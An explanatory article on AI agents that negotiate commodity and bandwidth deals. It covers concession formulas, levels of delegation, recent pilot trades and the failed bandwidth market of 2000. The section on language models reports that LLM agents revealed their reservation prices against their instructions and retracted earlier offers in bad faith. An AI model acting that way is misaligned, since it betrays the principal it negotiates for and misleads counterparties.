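# AI agents that negotiate commodity and bandwidth deals, and the limits placed on them

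## What does it mean for an AI agent to negotiate a commodity or bandwidth deal?

In automated negotiation, software bargains over a contract on behalf of a person or company. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1990s, at first with programs that calculated each offer from a formula. Many newer programs use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to bargain in ordinary sentences. A few companies have begun using these programs for real purchases. Much of the interest is in standard goods that firms buy repeatedly, such as chemicals, freight and network capacity.

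A negotiating agent is software that exchanges offers with another party, called the counterparty, and may have the power to accept one. The person or company it acts for is its principal. The counterparty may be a human salesperson or another company's agent. If the two sides agree, the result is a bilateral deal, a contract whose terms they have settled between themselves.

Suppose a company needs a link that carries 10 gigabits per second between two data centres for one month. It would pay at most $9,000, perhaps because another carrier has already quoted that figure. The network operator that owns the fibre would accept no less than $6,000. These are the two sides' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept, and the range between them is the bargaining zone. Any price inside the zone leaves both sides better off than no deal. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is $9,000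 − $6,000 = $3,000 at any price in the zone. At $7,500 each side gains $1,500, while at $8,800 the buyer gains $200 and the operator $2,800. Haggling over the price alone therefore divides the $3,000 without increasing it, and both sides lose their share if the talks fail.

Neither side knows the other's figure, so neither can tell at the outset whether an agreement is possible, as Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) point out in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, the paper behind much of the later work. If the operator had needed $9,500, there would have been no bargaining zone, and the right result would have been no deal.

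### Exchanges, auctions and drafting tools

A trading algorithm on an exchange has a narrower job than a negotiating agent. The exchange fixes every contract term except price and quantity, and it matches orders by a set rule, usually the best price first and then the earliest order. The algorithm sends, changes and cancels orders. It cannot ask for delivery a week later, and its owner usually does not know the other party to the trade.

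A bidder in an auction has little more room to negotiate. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) sort negotiations by what participants may do to a proposal. In the simplest case they can only accept or reject it. With more freedom they can change its values, which makes a counter-proposal, and with still more they can add or drop issues, as when a car salesman adds a year's insurance to close the sale. An auction rules out counter-proposals and new issues. Some designs leave the bidder almost nothing to work out. In an ordinary rising-price auction, for example, it should bid up to its reservation price and stop. Jennings and colleagues still count an auction as a negotiation, so it differs in degree from a bilateral deal over a network link, which normally allows all of these moves.

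Software that drafts offers for a person may use the same language model as a negotiating agent, but the agent sends its offers itself. If a purchasing manager reads a draft, edits it and sends it, the manager is doing the negotiating, using the software as a writing aid.

The word "agent" alone does not establish how autonomous a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reproduces one scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous systems, but notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. It is more useful to ask what a particular agent may do without approval.

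### How much the principal hands over

At the lowest degree of delegation, the agent only advises, so it is no different from the drafting tool. It reads the operator's quote for the link and suggests a counteroffer of $6,600, and an employee decides what to do with the suggestion.

At the next degree, the agent itself trades offers with the operator, reaches a price of, say, $7,600, and then waits for an employee's approval. The employee sees one finished proposal instead of a dozen messages, which saves time but leaves them knowing less about how the price was reached. The operator needs to know that the agreement is provisional until the employee approves it.

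An agent at the highest degree commits its principal on its own, within a mandate. The mandate is the principal's record of what the agent may buy or sell, with whom, at what price, in what quantity and until when. For the link, it might cover one 10-gigabit circuit between two named sites, from any of four approved operators, for at most $8,000. That ceiling can be lower than the reservation price. Here the company would pay up to $9,000 if it had to, but it wants the agent to pass any deal between $8,000 and $9,000 to a person for review, which is called escalation.

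*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an approver, the agent turns to them only if it fails, reaches a high-risk state, or meets a condition the user set beforehand. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and recommends stricter controls as autonomy rises. It traces such scales back to one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

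The agent with the $8,000 ceiling is at the fourth level on this scale, even though it may close most of its deals without anyone looking. It would reach the fifth only if the company had no way to intervene in a deal short of switching the agent off. An agent can therefore have full power to sign for its principal without being fully autonomous. One weakness of the fourth level is that users may disengage and approve without thought, and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open question.

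The main reason to delegate more of the negotiation to software is the volume of deals. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) reports that freight brokers, who match shippers' loads with trucking companies, negotiate thousands of rates a day, which is too many for anyone to give each one much thought. A company that rents one network link a year has far less reason to let software sign on its behalf.

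### Why standard goods look easy, and where they stop being standard

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as interchangeable regardless of who supplies it. Standard units, such as a tonne of fertiliser or a gigabit per second, let an agent compare quotes by arithmetic. Repeated purchases supply a record of past prices, spread the cost of building the agent over many contracts, and keep the loss from any one bad bargain small. Delivery is also easy to measure. A weighbridge and a laboratory test can confirm what arrived in a truck, and network equipment records throughput and delay continuously, so neither side has to rely on the other's opinion of the quality.

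Bandwidth has been a test case for negotiating agents almost from the start. Faratin and colleagues based their model on British Telecom's process for quoting customers the price of a network, in which up to six kinds of agent, including ones for sales, design and legal advice, bargained with one another. Bandwidth for a video conference is one of their examples of a service that an agent might buy. The negotiation has a hard deadline because an agreement is worthless once the conference should have begun.

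A price per unit means little until the parties have settled several other terms. A chemical comes in grades, and a buyer whose process needs high purity cannot use the cheaper, less pure one. A tonne at the factory gate is a different purchase from a tonne at the buyer's warehouse, because somebody has to pay for the transport and bear the loss if the cargo spoils. The delivery date also matters, most of all to a plant that is about to run out. Credit terms matter too, though they are easy to overlook. A seller who delivers now and collects the money in sixty days is making a loan, so a price that is sensible for a financially sound customer may be foolish for one close to bankruptcy.

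A network link is in some respects less standard than a chemical. It joins two particular places, so it is useless to a buyer who needs to connect two others, and one month's unused capacity cannot be stored for the next. Its quality also varies from minute to minute, so the contract has to specify a service level, meaning the promised performance on measures such as bandwidth, delay and availability.

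Suppose the operator offers the link at $7,200 with 99.9% availability, or at $7,700 with 99.99%. Over a thirty-day month, the first offer allows about 43 minutes of outage and the second about 4. If the buyer expects the link to be down for the full time allowed under either offer, and estimates that the extra 39 minutes would cost it $1,000 in lost business, the $7,700 offer is better by $500. An agent that compared only prices would choose the wrong one. Penalties also matter, because a 99.99% guarantee with no refund for breaking it may be worth less than a 99.9% guarantee with a generous refund.

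Faratin and colleagues list ten entries in the British Telecom system's contracts, which gives an idea of how much there is to settle. They include the price, the start and end dates, the volume the buyer may use, whether the agreement covers one job or many, and the penalty for each violation.

### Alternating offers

Two parties usually bargain by alternating offers. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or leaves. This continues until somebody accepts, somebody leaves or time runs out. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) turns this procedure into a message format for agents from different companies. Each offer carries a turn number and a deadline that neither side can move, and an acceptance must refer to a specific earlier offer.

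In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein found an exact solution for an idealised form of bargaining. He showed that if two rational bargainers know everything about each other, including how much each loses by waiting, they agree at once on a single predictable split. Real bargainers hide their limits and have to probe for each other's, so a practical agent needs a rule for how fast to concede to a counterparty whose limit it does not know.

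The classical rule comes from Faratin and colleagues. In a slightly simplified form, an agent's offer in round t is

offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/b)

Here the limit is the agent's reservation price, T is the number of rounds before its deadline, and b controls how the offer moves from the opening price to the limit. For any b, the offer equals the opening price at t = 0 and the limit at t = T. With b = 1, the agent concedes the same amount in every round. With b below 1, it makes most of its concessions late. Negotiators call this style Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for barely moving from his first offer to the unions. With b above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early, and Faratin and colleagues call it a Conceder.

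The agent also needs a rule for accepting offers. It accepts as soon as the counterparty's offer is at least as good as the counter-offer it was about to send.

If the buyer of the link opens at $5,000 and the operator at $10,000, with ten rounds and b = 1 on both sides, the buyer's offer rises by $400 a round and the operator's asking price falls by $400. The table shows the price each side's formula would produce in every round if no one accepted. The last column shows the offers of a more patient buyer.

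| Round | Seller asks (b = 1) | Buyer offers (b = 1) | Buyer offers (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $9,600 | $5,400 | $5,040 |
| 2 | $9,200 | $5,800 | $5,160 |
| 3 | $8,800 | $6,200 | $5,360 |
| 4 | $8,400 | $6,600 | $5,640 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| 6 | $7,600 | $7,400 | $6,440 |
| 7 | $7,200 | $7,800 | $6,960 |
| 8 | $6,800 | $8,200 | $7,560 |
| 9 | $6,400 | $8,600 | $8,240 |
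| 10 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

After six rounds, the buyer is offering $7,400 and the operator is asking $7,600. If the buyer moves first in each round, its formula calls for an offer of $7,800 in the seventh round. The operator's $7,600 is already better than that, so the buyer's agent accepts it. If the operator moves first, its agent accepts the buyer's $7,400 for the same reason. Either way, two equally patient agents end up within $100 of the middle.

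If the buyer's b is 0.5 instead, the exponent becomes 2. Halfway to the deadline, the buyer has made only a quarter of its total concession and is offering $6,000 instead of $7,000. The two sides' offers cross in the eighth round. With the buyer moving first, the price is $7,200, so conceding later saves the buyer $400.

The patient buyer also risks losing the deal. Suppose the operator has another customer waiting and leaves after the seventh round, when the buyer is offering $6,960 and the operator is asking $7,200. The two then lose a surplus of $3,000 over a gap of $240. The buyer with b = 1 would have bought its link by then.

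Nguyen and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated ten-round freight negotiations over invented loads, running 21,000 for each tactic. Two of the three researchers work for a freight firm, but the study used none of its data. A patient broker (b = 0.6) reached agreement 66.0% of the time and, in those deals, saved 72.2% of the range between its lowest and highest price. A quicker broker (b = 2) reached agreement 72.3% of the time but saved only 63.6% of the range when it did. Averaged over all attempts, the patient broker saved about 48% of the range and the quicker one about 46%, so patience is slightly better if a failed negotiation is no worse than paying the maximum price. Failure may be much worse than that for a broker left with a load that nobody will carry.

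No value of b is right in general, and Faratin and colleagues left the choice to whoever builds the agent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate b as 3 divided by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest price and its target. This gives sensible behaviour in freight, where the gaps in their simulations run from 0.5% to 10%. The formula would need adjusting for the link, where the buyer's limit is 80% above its opening offer. That makes b about 0.04, so the buyer would still be offering roughly $5,240 in round nine. This works well against the steady seller in the table, and the buyer gets the link for $6,400 in the last round. But against a seller that holds out as long as it does, a buyer that moves first has no acceptable offer to take in round ten, so it offers its full $9,000 and pays it.

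Besides tactics based on time, Faratin and colleagues describe tactics that imitate the counterparty's last concession and tactics that respond to a dwindling resource, such as the bandwidth an operator has left to sell or the number of rival sellers still in the talks. An agent can combine these tactics by weighting them, and can change the weights as the deadline approaches.

### What a language model adds

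All of this ran on ordinary code long before language models, and it still does. But the formula can handle only the issues its builder gave it. Faratin and colleagues score contracts with many terms by rating each term between 0 and 1, multiplying each rating by the term's weight, and adding the results. Somebody still has to list the terms, their ranges and their weights before the talks begin, and each side has to send offers that the other's program can read.

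A language model relaxes both conditions. It can interpret a reply such as "the price is fine, but we can't start before the fifth" and negotiate only the start date. It can also respond to terms that neither side listed in advance, such as a lower monthly rate that the operator offers in return for a three-month contract.

New issues matter because they can enlarge the surplus, which haggling over price does not. Albayaydh and Zhao use a small test case in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values A at two points a unit and B at one, and the second has the opposite preferences. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but gives them a combined 300 points, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400. The buyer and the operator can gain in the same way if a start date three days later matters little to the buyer but saves the operator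 an expensive weekend installation. The evidence on whether language models find such trades is mixed.

A principal who lets a language model set prices instead of a formula loses predictability. The formula with b = 0.5 produces $6,960 in round seven every time. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to a different price on the next run. Nguyen and colleagues let a model of 20 billion parameters set the broker's prices without a formula, and it retracted an earlier offer by going below it 2.64 times per negotiation on average, which counts as bad faith in bargaining. They had deliberately left out any instruction against this, so the figure describes an unconstrained model, and a better prompt would probably lower it. The quick-conceding formula with b = 2 also retracted offers when the broker's target price changed during the talks, about once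 in every four negotiations.

A model can also give away information that a formula never transmits. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), small OpenAI models played both sides of a house sale, and several of the sellers revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. In the link deal, that would mean telling the buyer about the $6,000.

It may even be unclear whether the agents have made a deal. In one batch of 30 free-text negotiations between small models, Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded three failures. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two were agreements the software had missed, one because the agent never used the word "accept" and the other because the word was not on a line of its own. In the third, the agent had made a counter-proposal and accepted it in the same message. A misreading in these laboratory games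 affects only a data point, but between companies it could lead one side to install a circuit that the other does not think it has ordered.

One remedy, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, is to have a formula compute every price and use the language model only to turn the numbers into polite messages. The counterparty's text never reaches the formula, and once the broker has made an offer, it cannot later offer less. However, the system negotiates only the freight rate. Nguyen and colleagues leave pickup times and payment terms to future work, and a person would still have to handle an offer of a lower rate for a three-month contract.

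## Which deals have AI agents negotiated so far?

The two best-documented trades with AI agents bargaining on both sides date from November 2026. In one, the Russian fertiliser maker PhosAgro bought a chemical reagent from Pharcos, an Indian supplier. In the other, Microsoft traded a US Treasury bill with the Bank of New York Mellon (BNY). People approved the result each time. In three other trials, one in currency exchange and two in network capacity, agents did related tasks such as comparing quotes or placing orders, but no two agents bargained with each other.

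| Case | Value | Whose agents | What they negotiated | Who approved | Did money move? | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhosAgro buys reagent from Pharcos, November 2026 | Over 30 million rupees (about $323,000) | Both sides' | Price, batch size, delivery terms | People who had followed the talks | No payment reported | PhosAgro and Sber, the bank that runs the platform |
| Microsoft and BNY trade a Treasury bill, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Both sides' | Price | People, once the agents had agreed | Presumably, after the approval | The two companies; Bloomberg saw a transcript |
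| Hyundai Card buys euros through JPMorgan, November 2026 | Up to €800,000, simulated | Both sides' | Nothing | Fixed rules, with people for exceptions | No | The two companies |
| Colt prices network connections, March 2026 | Not disclosed | Seller's | Nothing | Colt's staff, quote by quote | Not part of the trial | Colt and Microsoft |
| Console Connect takes network orders from chatbots, 2025 | Not disclosed | Buyer's | Nothing | The user who types the request | Not reported | Console Connect |

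### A hundred tonnes of reagent

On 27 November the Russian state news agency TASS, citing Sber's press service, reported that PhosAgro had bought 100 tonnes of a reagent from Pharcos Speciality Ltd for more than 30 million rupees, or about 300,000 rupees ($3,230) a tonne. PhosAgro needs such reagents to separate the useful mineral in apatite-nepheline ore from the rest of the rock. Some reposts of the announcement overstate the total price tenfold.

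PhosAgro's agent ran on GigaNetwork, a platform that Sber built for deals between companies' agents. Pharcos used an agent from CoRover.ai, an Indian developer. Sber says the buyer's agent asks the supplier's agent for a commercial offer, and the two then negotiate the price, batch size and other delivery terms. The Russian newspaper AiF, which reported from the conference where Sber announced the deal, says the agents haggled a little and settled on better terms.

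"Better" is hard to interpret here because neither report gives the supplier's opening offer, the number of rounds or a competing quote. They don't name the reagent or its grade either, so an outsider cannot compare $3,230 a tonne with the going price. A seller can make the final price look like an improvement by starting high. If the operator in the link example asked $10,000 and came down to $8,900, the buyer's agent could report an 11% discount, yet its principal would keep only $100 of the $3,000 surplus.

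It is also uncertain how hard the two sides bargained. Andrey Guryev, PhosAgro's head, told the conference that his company and its Indian colleagues had developed the two agents together. Companies preparing a joint showcase want a deal, so neither has much reason to let its agent refuse one. The purchase is therefore better evidence that the platform can handle a cross-border negotiation than that either agent negotiates well.

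Sber's account gives more detail about the controls. Bank-grade identification and a digital signature let each side check whose agent it is dealing with. At the bank, the client sets the agent's authority, limits and approved counterparties, and the payment system enforces them. GigaNetwork also writes the main events of the deal to a blockchain, a shared ledger in which nobody can change past entries unnoticed. AiF reports that the Indian part of the record is in India and the Russian part in Russia.

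The limits and the counterparty list, as TASS describes them, apply when money is about to leave the account, which is after the agent has made its promises. If the buyer's agent in the link deal accepted $8,500 when its mandate allowed $8,000, a bank with this kind of rule would refuse the payment, but by then the operator might have reserved the fibre and turned another customer away. Prime's *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), a Russian business-news version of the same press release, says that each agent acts within the powers its company has granted, but does not explain what would stop an agent from making an offer that exceeded them.

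The agents may also have been less independent than AiF's account suggests. AiF says the two agents found each other, but if PhosAgro's list of approved counterparties was in force, somebody must have added Pharcos to it before PhosAgro's agent could pay.

AiF reports that people watched the whole process because the sum was substantial, and that they approved the deal at the end. The purchase therefore falls at the middle degree of delegation, where the agent bargains and a person decides, although according to Prime's headline the agents carried out the deal themselves. AiF does not identify the people or make clear whether both companies had to approve.

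None of the three reports states that PhosAgro has paid or that the reagent has arrived. TASS calls the transaction complete, but the remarks it reports from Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, are mostly about finding a partner and agreeing terms before the first payment. All three reports rely on what Sber and PhosAgro chose to announce, and none quotes Pharcos or CoRover.ai.

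Vedyakhin told the conference that the deal was important because it was routine, and companies can easily repeat a routine purchase. That is reasonable, since most of what a fertiliser plant buys is routine. But people can easily watch one such purchase from start to finish, not a thousand, and companies will save much labour only if they stop trying to watch every one.

### The pilots before it

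PhosAgro had already tried the platform in Russia. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (2026) lists four pilots between Russian companies that Sber described when it launched GigaNetwork in June 2026. PhosAgro bought electrical components from a distributor, ETM. iSource and Arktik Energostroy selected and bought a planetary gearbox, a part for heavy machinery. The airline Aeroflot and Sber demonstrated the automated purchase of air tickets for employees, and Trivio and Trivio Service showed how agents could organise business trips within a group of companies. The last two pilots are weaker evidence about negotiation, because software can buy an air ticket at the listed fare without haggling and companies in the same group have little reason to bargain hard with each other.

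Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Сбер представил платформу GigaNetwork, в которой цифровые помощники самостоятельно проводят сделки* describes what is probably the same PhosAgro pilot. The newspaper reports that the agents successfully bought a pallet of equipment, then arranged and paid for its delivery to the buyer's warehouse. If so, the pilot did include a real payment, at least for the delivery. A company executive said such a deal used to take several days of contact between purchasing and sales staff and now took a few minutes.

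The two reports differ on the role of people. Komsomolskaya Pravda describes successful deals without human participation, while CNews, relaying Sber, says a person sets the goals and the agent's authority and checks the result. Both may be right if people wrote the mandate beforehand and reviewed the outcome afterwards. In that case, the agent had more freedom in the small domestic purchase than in the larger Indian one. It is sensible to hand over authority on smaller deals first.

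Sber also claims that the platform can cut transaction costs by up to 90%. CNews doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and it is a maximum, not an average. It also excludes the price paid for the link itself. If arranging the network link takes $400 worth of staff time, a 90% cut saves the buyer $360. But if the agent agrees to pay $7,900 when an employee would have got the link for $7,500, the buyer loses $400, which is more than the saving.

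In June, Sber said the platform would later connect escrow, bank guarantees and insurance automatically. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. None of the November reports mentions any of these protections in the Pharcos deal.

### A Treasury bill

A Treasury bill is a loan to the US government for a year or less. The investor pays less than the bill's face value and collects the full amount at the end. Unlike a chemical, a bill has no grade and doesn't need shipping, and the buyer needn't worry about which dealer it came from. Once the parties have chosen a bill and an amount, there is little left to negotiate except the price.

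AI agents for BNY and Microsoft have negotiated a bond trade. BNY announced it on 17 November in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, calling it the first of its kind. According to *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent the limits of an acceptable deal. The two agents then negotiated until they agreed on a price, and people approved the trade.

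The agents communicated through the Agentic Negotiation Protocol, a control layer that BNY had built. It admitted only authorised agents and let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way before accepting them. The confirmation step addresses a failure in Albayaydh and Zhao's laboratory games, where software and agents disagreed about whether a deal existed. According to PYMNTS, a payments industry news outlet, the protocol records the messages, the control checks and the human decisions.

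Laide Majiyagbe, BNY's head of markets, told Bloomberg that the bank had identified what the agents were allowed to do and whom they could interact with. BNY was therefore both Microsoft's counterparty and the operator of the system that policed the talks, which is a reason for some caution. In the link deal, the equivalent would be a network operator running the software that decides what the buyer's agent may accept. Nothing suggests that BNY took advantage of its position, and Microsoft can protect its own interests, but a smaller client might want to run its own check.

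Bloomberg's journalists reviewed a transcript of the negotiation, so there is better evidence for this trade than for the other one in November. They found the agents far more polite than Wall Street traders usually are. A transcript can show that two programs exchanged offers, but to judge the bargain, readers would also need the price, each side's limits and the market price at the time. Bloomberg's report gives none of these, nor the size of the trade.

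A Treasury bill also leaves little room for a bad bargain. Dealers usually quote a bill by its discount rate, d, and a bill with n days left costs

price = face value × (1 − d × n/360)

At a discount rate of 3.60%, a 90-day bill with a face value of $10 million costs $9,910,000. At 3.61% it costs $9,909,750, so a mistake of a hundredth of a percentage point changes the price by $250. An agent can also check any offer against a reference price, since dealers are quoting rates at the time. The network link has no reference price, and its bargaining zone covers a third of the buyer's maximum. An agent that does well with Treasury bills has shown that it can follow a procedure, which is necessary but far from sufficient for negotiating the link.

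BNY seems to have deliberately chosen an easy case. The report describes the trade as a proof of concept, and the bank plans to extend the system to foreign-exchange payments, collateral terms, contract negotiations and repo deals, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. PYMNTS also lists negotiations among more than two parties. In several of these, the agents would have to give up something on one term to gain on another, as they would with a network contract.

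Majiyagbe sees room for agents between fully electronic trading and deals that human brokers negotiate in conversation. Agents might open a market to clients for whom hiring people to trade there was never worthwhile.

In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 32% of chief financial officers expressed high interest in agents for treasury management, while 47% would give them no access. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships have value. The traders have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs, but the concern about rogue agents does not depend on that interest.

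### A currency test without bargaining

JPMorgan and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, ran a test with controls similar to those in the BNY trade, but the agents did a different task. According to iProUP, an Argentine business site, the test simulated the finances of a global company with subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt. Whenever the Frankfurt subsidiary's account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from London.

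The agent asked three banks for quotes and chose the best one for a purchase of up to €800,000. An agent from Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain payments business, represented one bank, and the test simulated the other two. The Kinexys agent then checked the requesting agent's identity and authority before carrying out the exchange. No real money moved.

Hyundai Card's agent did not bargain, because it could only accept or reject a quote. Hyundai Card and JP Morgan plan to test negotiation in the next phase, although CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans* describes them as already testing agents that can negotiate. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that the next phase is planned for the first half of 2027, when the companies want to see whether agents can bargain, reach agreement and pay each other directly.

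Kinexys developed the agents for both companies, while Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and the permissions. The test therefore shows little about whether agents from different developers could communicate with each other. The purchase from Pharcos is better evidence of that, because its agent came from another company in another country.

The system automatically approved requests within the limits and either rejected the others or passed them to a person. The most useful result of the demonstration was that a fixed rule blocked an exchange that would have pushed the sterling account in London below its minimum. The agent had a legitimate reason for the exchange, which was to keep enough euros in Frankfurt. An agent that looks after one target in a business with several can easily come into conflict with the others.

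Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys described the approach as drawing a box around the agent. If a company authorises an agent to transact up to $5 million, the system rejects anything larger. "The agent will never be able to do anything out of the box", he told CNBC. That is true only of the things the company sets limits on. A limit on the amount would not stop an agent from buying €800,000 at a poor rate, so a negotiating agent also needs a limit on the price. No counterparty in the test was trying to talk the agent up to such a limit, so the test could not show how an agent behaves under that pressure.

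Toh also said that accountability and the risk of letting agents transact without direct oversight were bigger hurdles than the technology. His colleague Ollie Harris warned that an agent can make a wrong decision without being sure that it is wrong. JPMorgan has set no date for a commercial launch. It blocks all outside AI agents from its retail customers' accounts, as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed in October.

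### Software against human sellers

In the oldest commercial use of negotiating agents, only the buyer uses one. A large company has thousands of suppliers, and its purchasing staff have time to negotiate with only the most important, but software can negotiate with the rest. Pactum, which sells such software, has worked with the retailer Walmart and the shipping company Maersk. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone use AI negotiators on more supplier deals than any human team could manage, and that the resulting contracts are binding.

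If this is accurate, these agents have negotiated far more business than the ones in the November trades. They also work under different conditions, because they negotiate with human suppliers, who can telephone a buyer they have known for years or ignore the message. Success with these suppliers does not show that the same software could match another company's agent, which can tirelessly try hundreds of phrasings to see which one works.

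The settlement rate, or share of suppliers that reach an agreement, and the average saving would help in judging the software, but only if read together. Suppose an agent approaches 100 suppliers of equal size, and half agree to cut their prices by an average of 2%. The company can truthfully report savings of 2%, but its total spending with the 100 suppliers has fallen by 1%.

The saving also depends on what would have happened without the agent. If an employee would have contacted these suppliers, the baseline is the deal that employee would have reached. Otherwise, it is what the suppliers would have charged without any negotiation, and some might have raised their prices. If a supplier cut its price in exchange for faster payment, the saving must also be adjusted because the buyer gave up its money sooner.

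Ideally, someone other than the software's vendor or the buyer would make these comparisons, randomly assigning similar suppliers to negotiate with the software, with a person or not at all. The number of binding contracts shows that large companies trust software with real purchases, but not whether the terms are good, since a company could sign thousands of contracts on mediocre terms.

Oil and gas deals are larger and involve more paperwork, and there is at least one proposal to use AI agents in negotiating them. Ismath's *AI Agents for Document Automation and Negotiation Between Buyers and Sellers* is a research plan, without results, for a system that would extract the quantity, price, grade and delivery terms from trading documents and then mediate between the two sides. It aims to shorten deals from months to days. Unlike the agents described so far, this AI broker would work with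 both parties' preferences and constraints. In the link deal, such a broker might have both the $9,000 and the $6,000 figures. It could immediately determine that a deal was possible, but both sides would have to trust it not to reveal their figures to each other.

### Network capacity

The two bandwidth cases cover quoting, which comes before a negotiation, and ordering, which comes after it. Colt Technology Services, a network operator, worked with Microsoft on an agent that prices connections for business customers. These quotes are complicated because a customer may need links in several countries, each with its own route, service level and contract terms. In *Colt tests agentic AI with Microsoft for enterprise pricing*, Wang (2026) reports that the companies trained the agent in three days to cover most of Colt's markets, and that the agent cut quoting time from several days to about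 ten minutes.

Colt's staff review every quote before it goes to the customer, so the agent is a drafting tool. The companies call it a proof of concept and put its accuracy at around 99%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an accurate quote. If it means that one quote in a hundred is wrong, the cost of that error could range from a few dollars on a single link to more than the other 99 quotes earn, if the quote is for forty offices and is missing a zero. Wang says people are kept in the approval loop because such mistakes are costly.

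Faster quotes could make haggling practical where it was not before. If a buyer wants to rent a link for a month and the operator takes three days to work out each price, ten rounds of offers would take the whole month. If each price takes ten minutes, the same ten rounds take less than two hours. This assumes that staff no longer review each price, or that they have approved a range of prices in advance.

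Console Connect, which sells network capacity on demand, has tested letting customers buy it through AI assistants. Its slides in *Accelerate Your Automation Journey* (2025), a presentation by the industry association Mplify at one of its events, describe a trial that connected the general-purpose assistants Claude and ChatGPT to the standard interfaces customers use to check addresses, request quotes and place orders. Users could then type requests in plain English. One example asks for the price of a 10-gigabit port in a Tokyo data centre, and another tells the assistant to order it and report when the connection is active.

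That is similar to the purchase of the 10-gigabit link, except that the operator sets the price and the buyer can only accept or reject it. Console Connect reports that the assistants retrieved quotes and placed orders within minutes. It also claims that the approach cut a large carrier's integration time (the time needed to connect two companies' systems) by at least half, but this has no bearing on the price. It is unclear from the slides whether any order led to a working, paid-for connection.

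Neither trial was a live bandwidth deal between two agents. The Console Connect trial included only a price request and an order. To negotiate the price of the Tokyo port, the assistant would need a way to make a lower offer, and Console Connect would need a program with the authority to accept it.

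## How would agents buy and sell bandwidth?

In the late 1990s, long before language models could negotiate, start-ups and energy traders tried to make network capacity a commodity that could be bought and sold like gas or wheat. Their market collapsed within about four years, and slow haggling was only one of its problems. Newer plans still involve haggling, but agents would do it. Three Huawei researchers have described how agents could handle a purchase from the first request to changes during service, and other researchers have tested agents that divide up a mobile network's capacity.

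### The bandwidth market of 2000

Early bandwidth marketplaces included Band-X in London and RateXchange in San Francisco. RateXchange wanted to closely resemble a commodity market, so it brought in an expert from the Kansas wheat exchange, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bandwidth's New Bargaineers*. It already offered standard contracts and planned to test the quality of sellers' circuits.

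In 1999, leasing a high-speed line could take weeks to negotiate and set up. MIT Technology Review's *Bandwidth Trading Hits the Big Time* (1999) reported that the energy company Enron planned to cut this to seconds with standard contracts and its own switching facility. *Enron Opens Bandwidth Commodity Trading Service* (Ginty, 1999) describes Enron's first contract, for a DS-3 line between New York and Los Angeles. A DS-3 carries about 45 megabits per second, so it would take more than 200 of them to match the 10-gigabit link.

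Trading grew quickly at first. According to eWeek's *Bandwidth Traders Gleeful Amid Gloom*, Enron handled 321 bandwidth trades in 2000, and one of its vice-presidents claimed more than twice that business in the first quarter of 2001. The research firm Ovum predicted that traders would exchange $20 billion of contracts a year by 2006. In August, eWeek's *Wall St. Trades Bandwidth* (2001) reported that Morgan Stanley and Cantor Fitzgerald had just joined the market. Enron went bankrupt in December, and about a month later Groom reported for Reuters that hardly any trading was left.

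The number of trades had been a poor guide to demand. A RateXchange executive told Groom that before the collapse, most trading was between the big energy companies. Sales between traders add to the volume, but the market eventually needs buyers who will use the lines to send data.

Enron's technology was also in doubt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued seven former executives and employees of the broadband unit. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, to turn capacity into a commodity, Enron had to measure and control the amount and quality each buyer received. Enron announced in April 1999 that its network could do this, but the SEC alleged that it could not. The SEC also alleged that the unit had no recurring revenue in 2000 and that virtually all its income that year came from one-off asset sales and swaps.

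Capacity's *Is bandwidth a tradable commodity?* points out that Enron's rivals failed too, so Enron's conduct cannot be the whole explanation. There was far too much fibre. Industry experts told Groom that 10% or less of the fibre installed in the United States was in use. A buyer who can find spare capacity at any time has little need to reserve it or to insure against a price rise. An industry group that included Enron wrote a standard contract, but it never caught on with sellers. A Band-X executive said that carriers had little incentive to standardise until the glut had cleared and prices had recovered.

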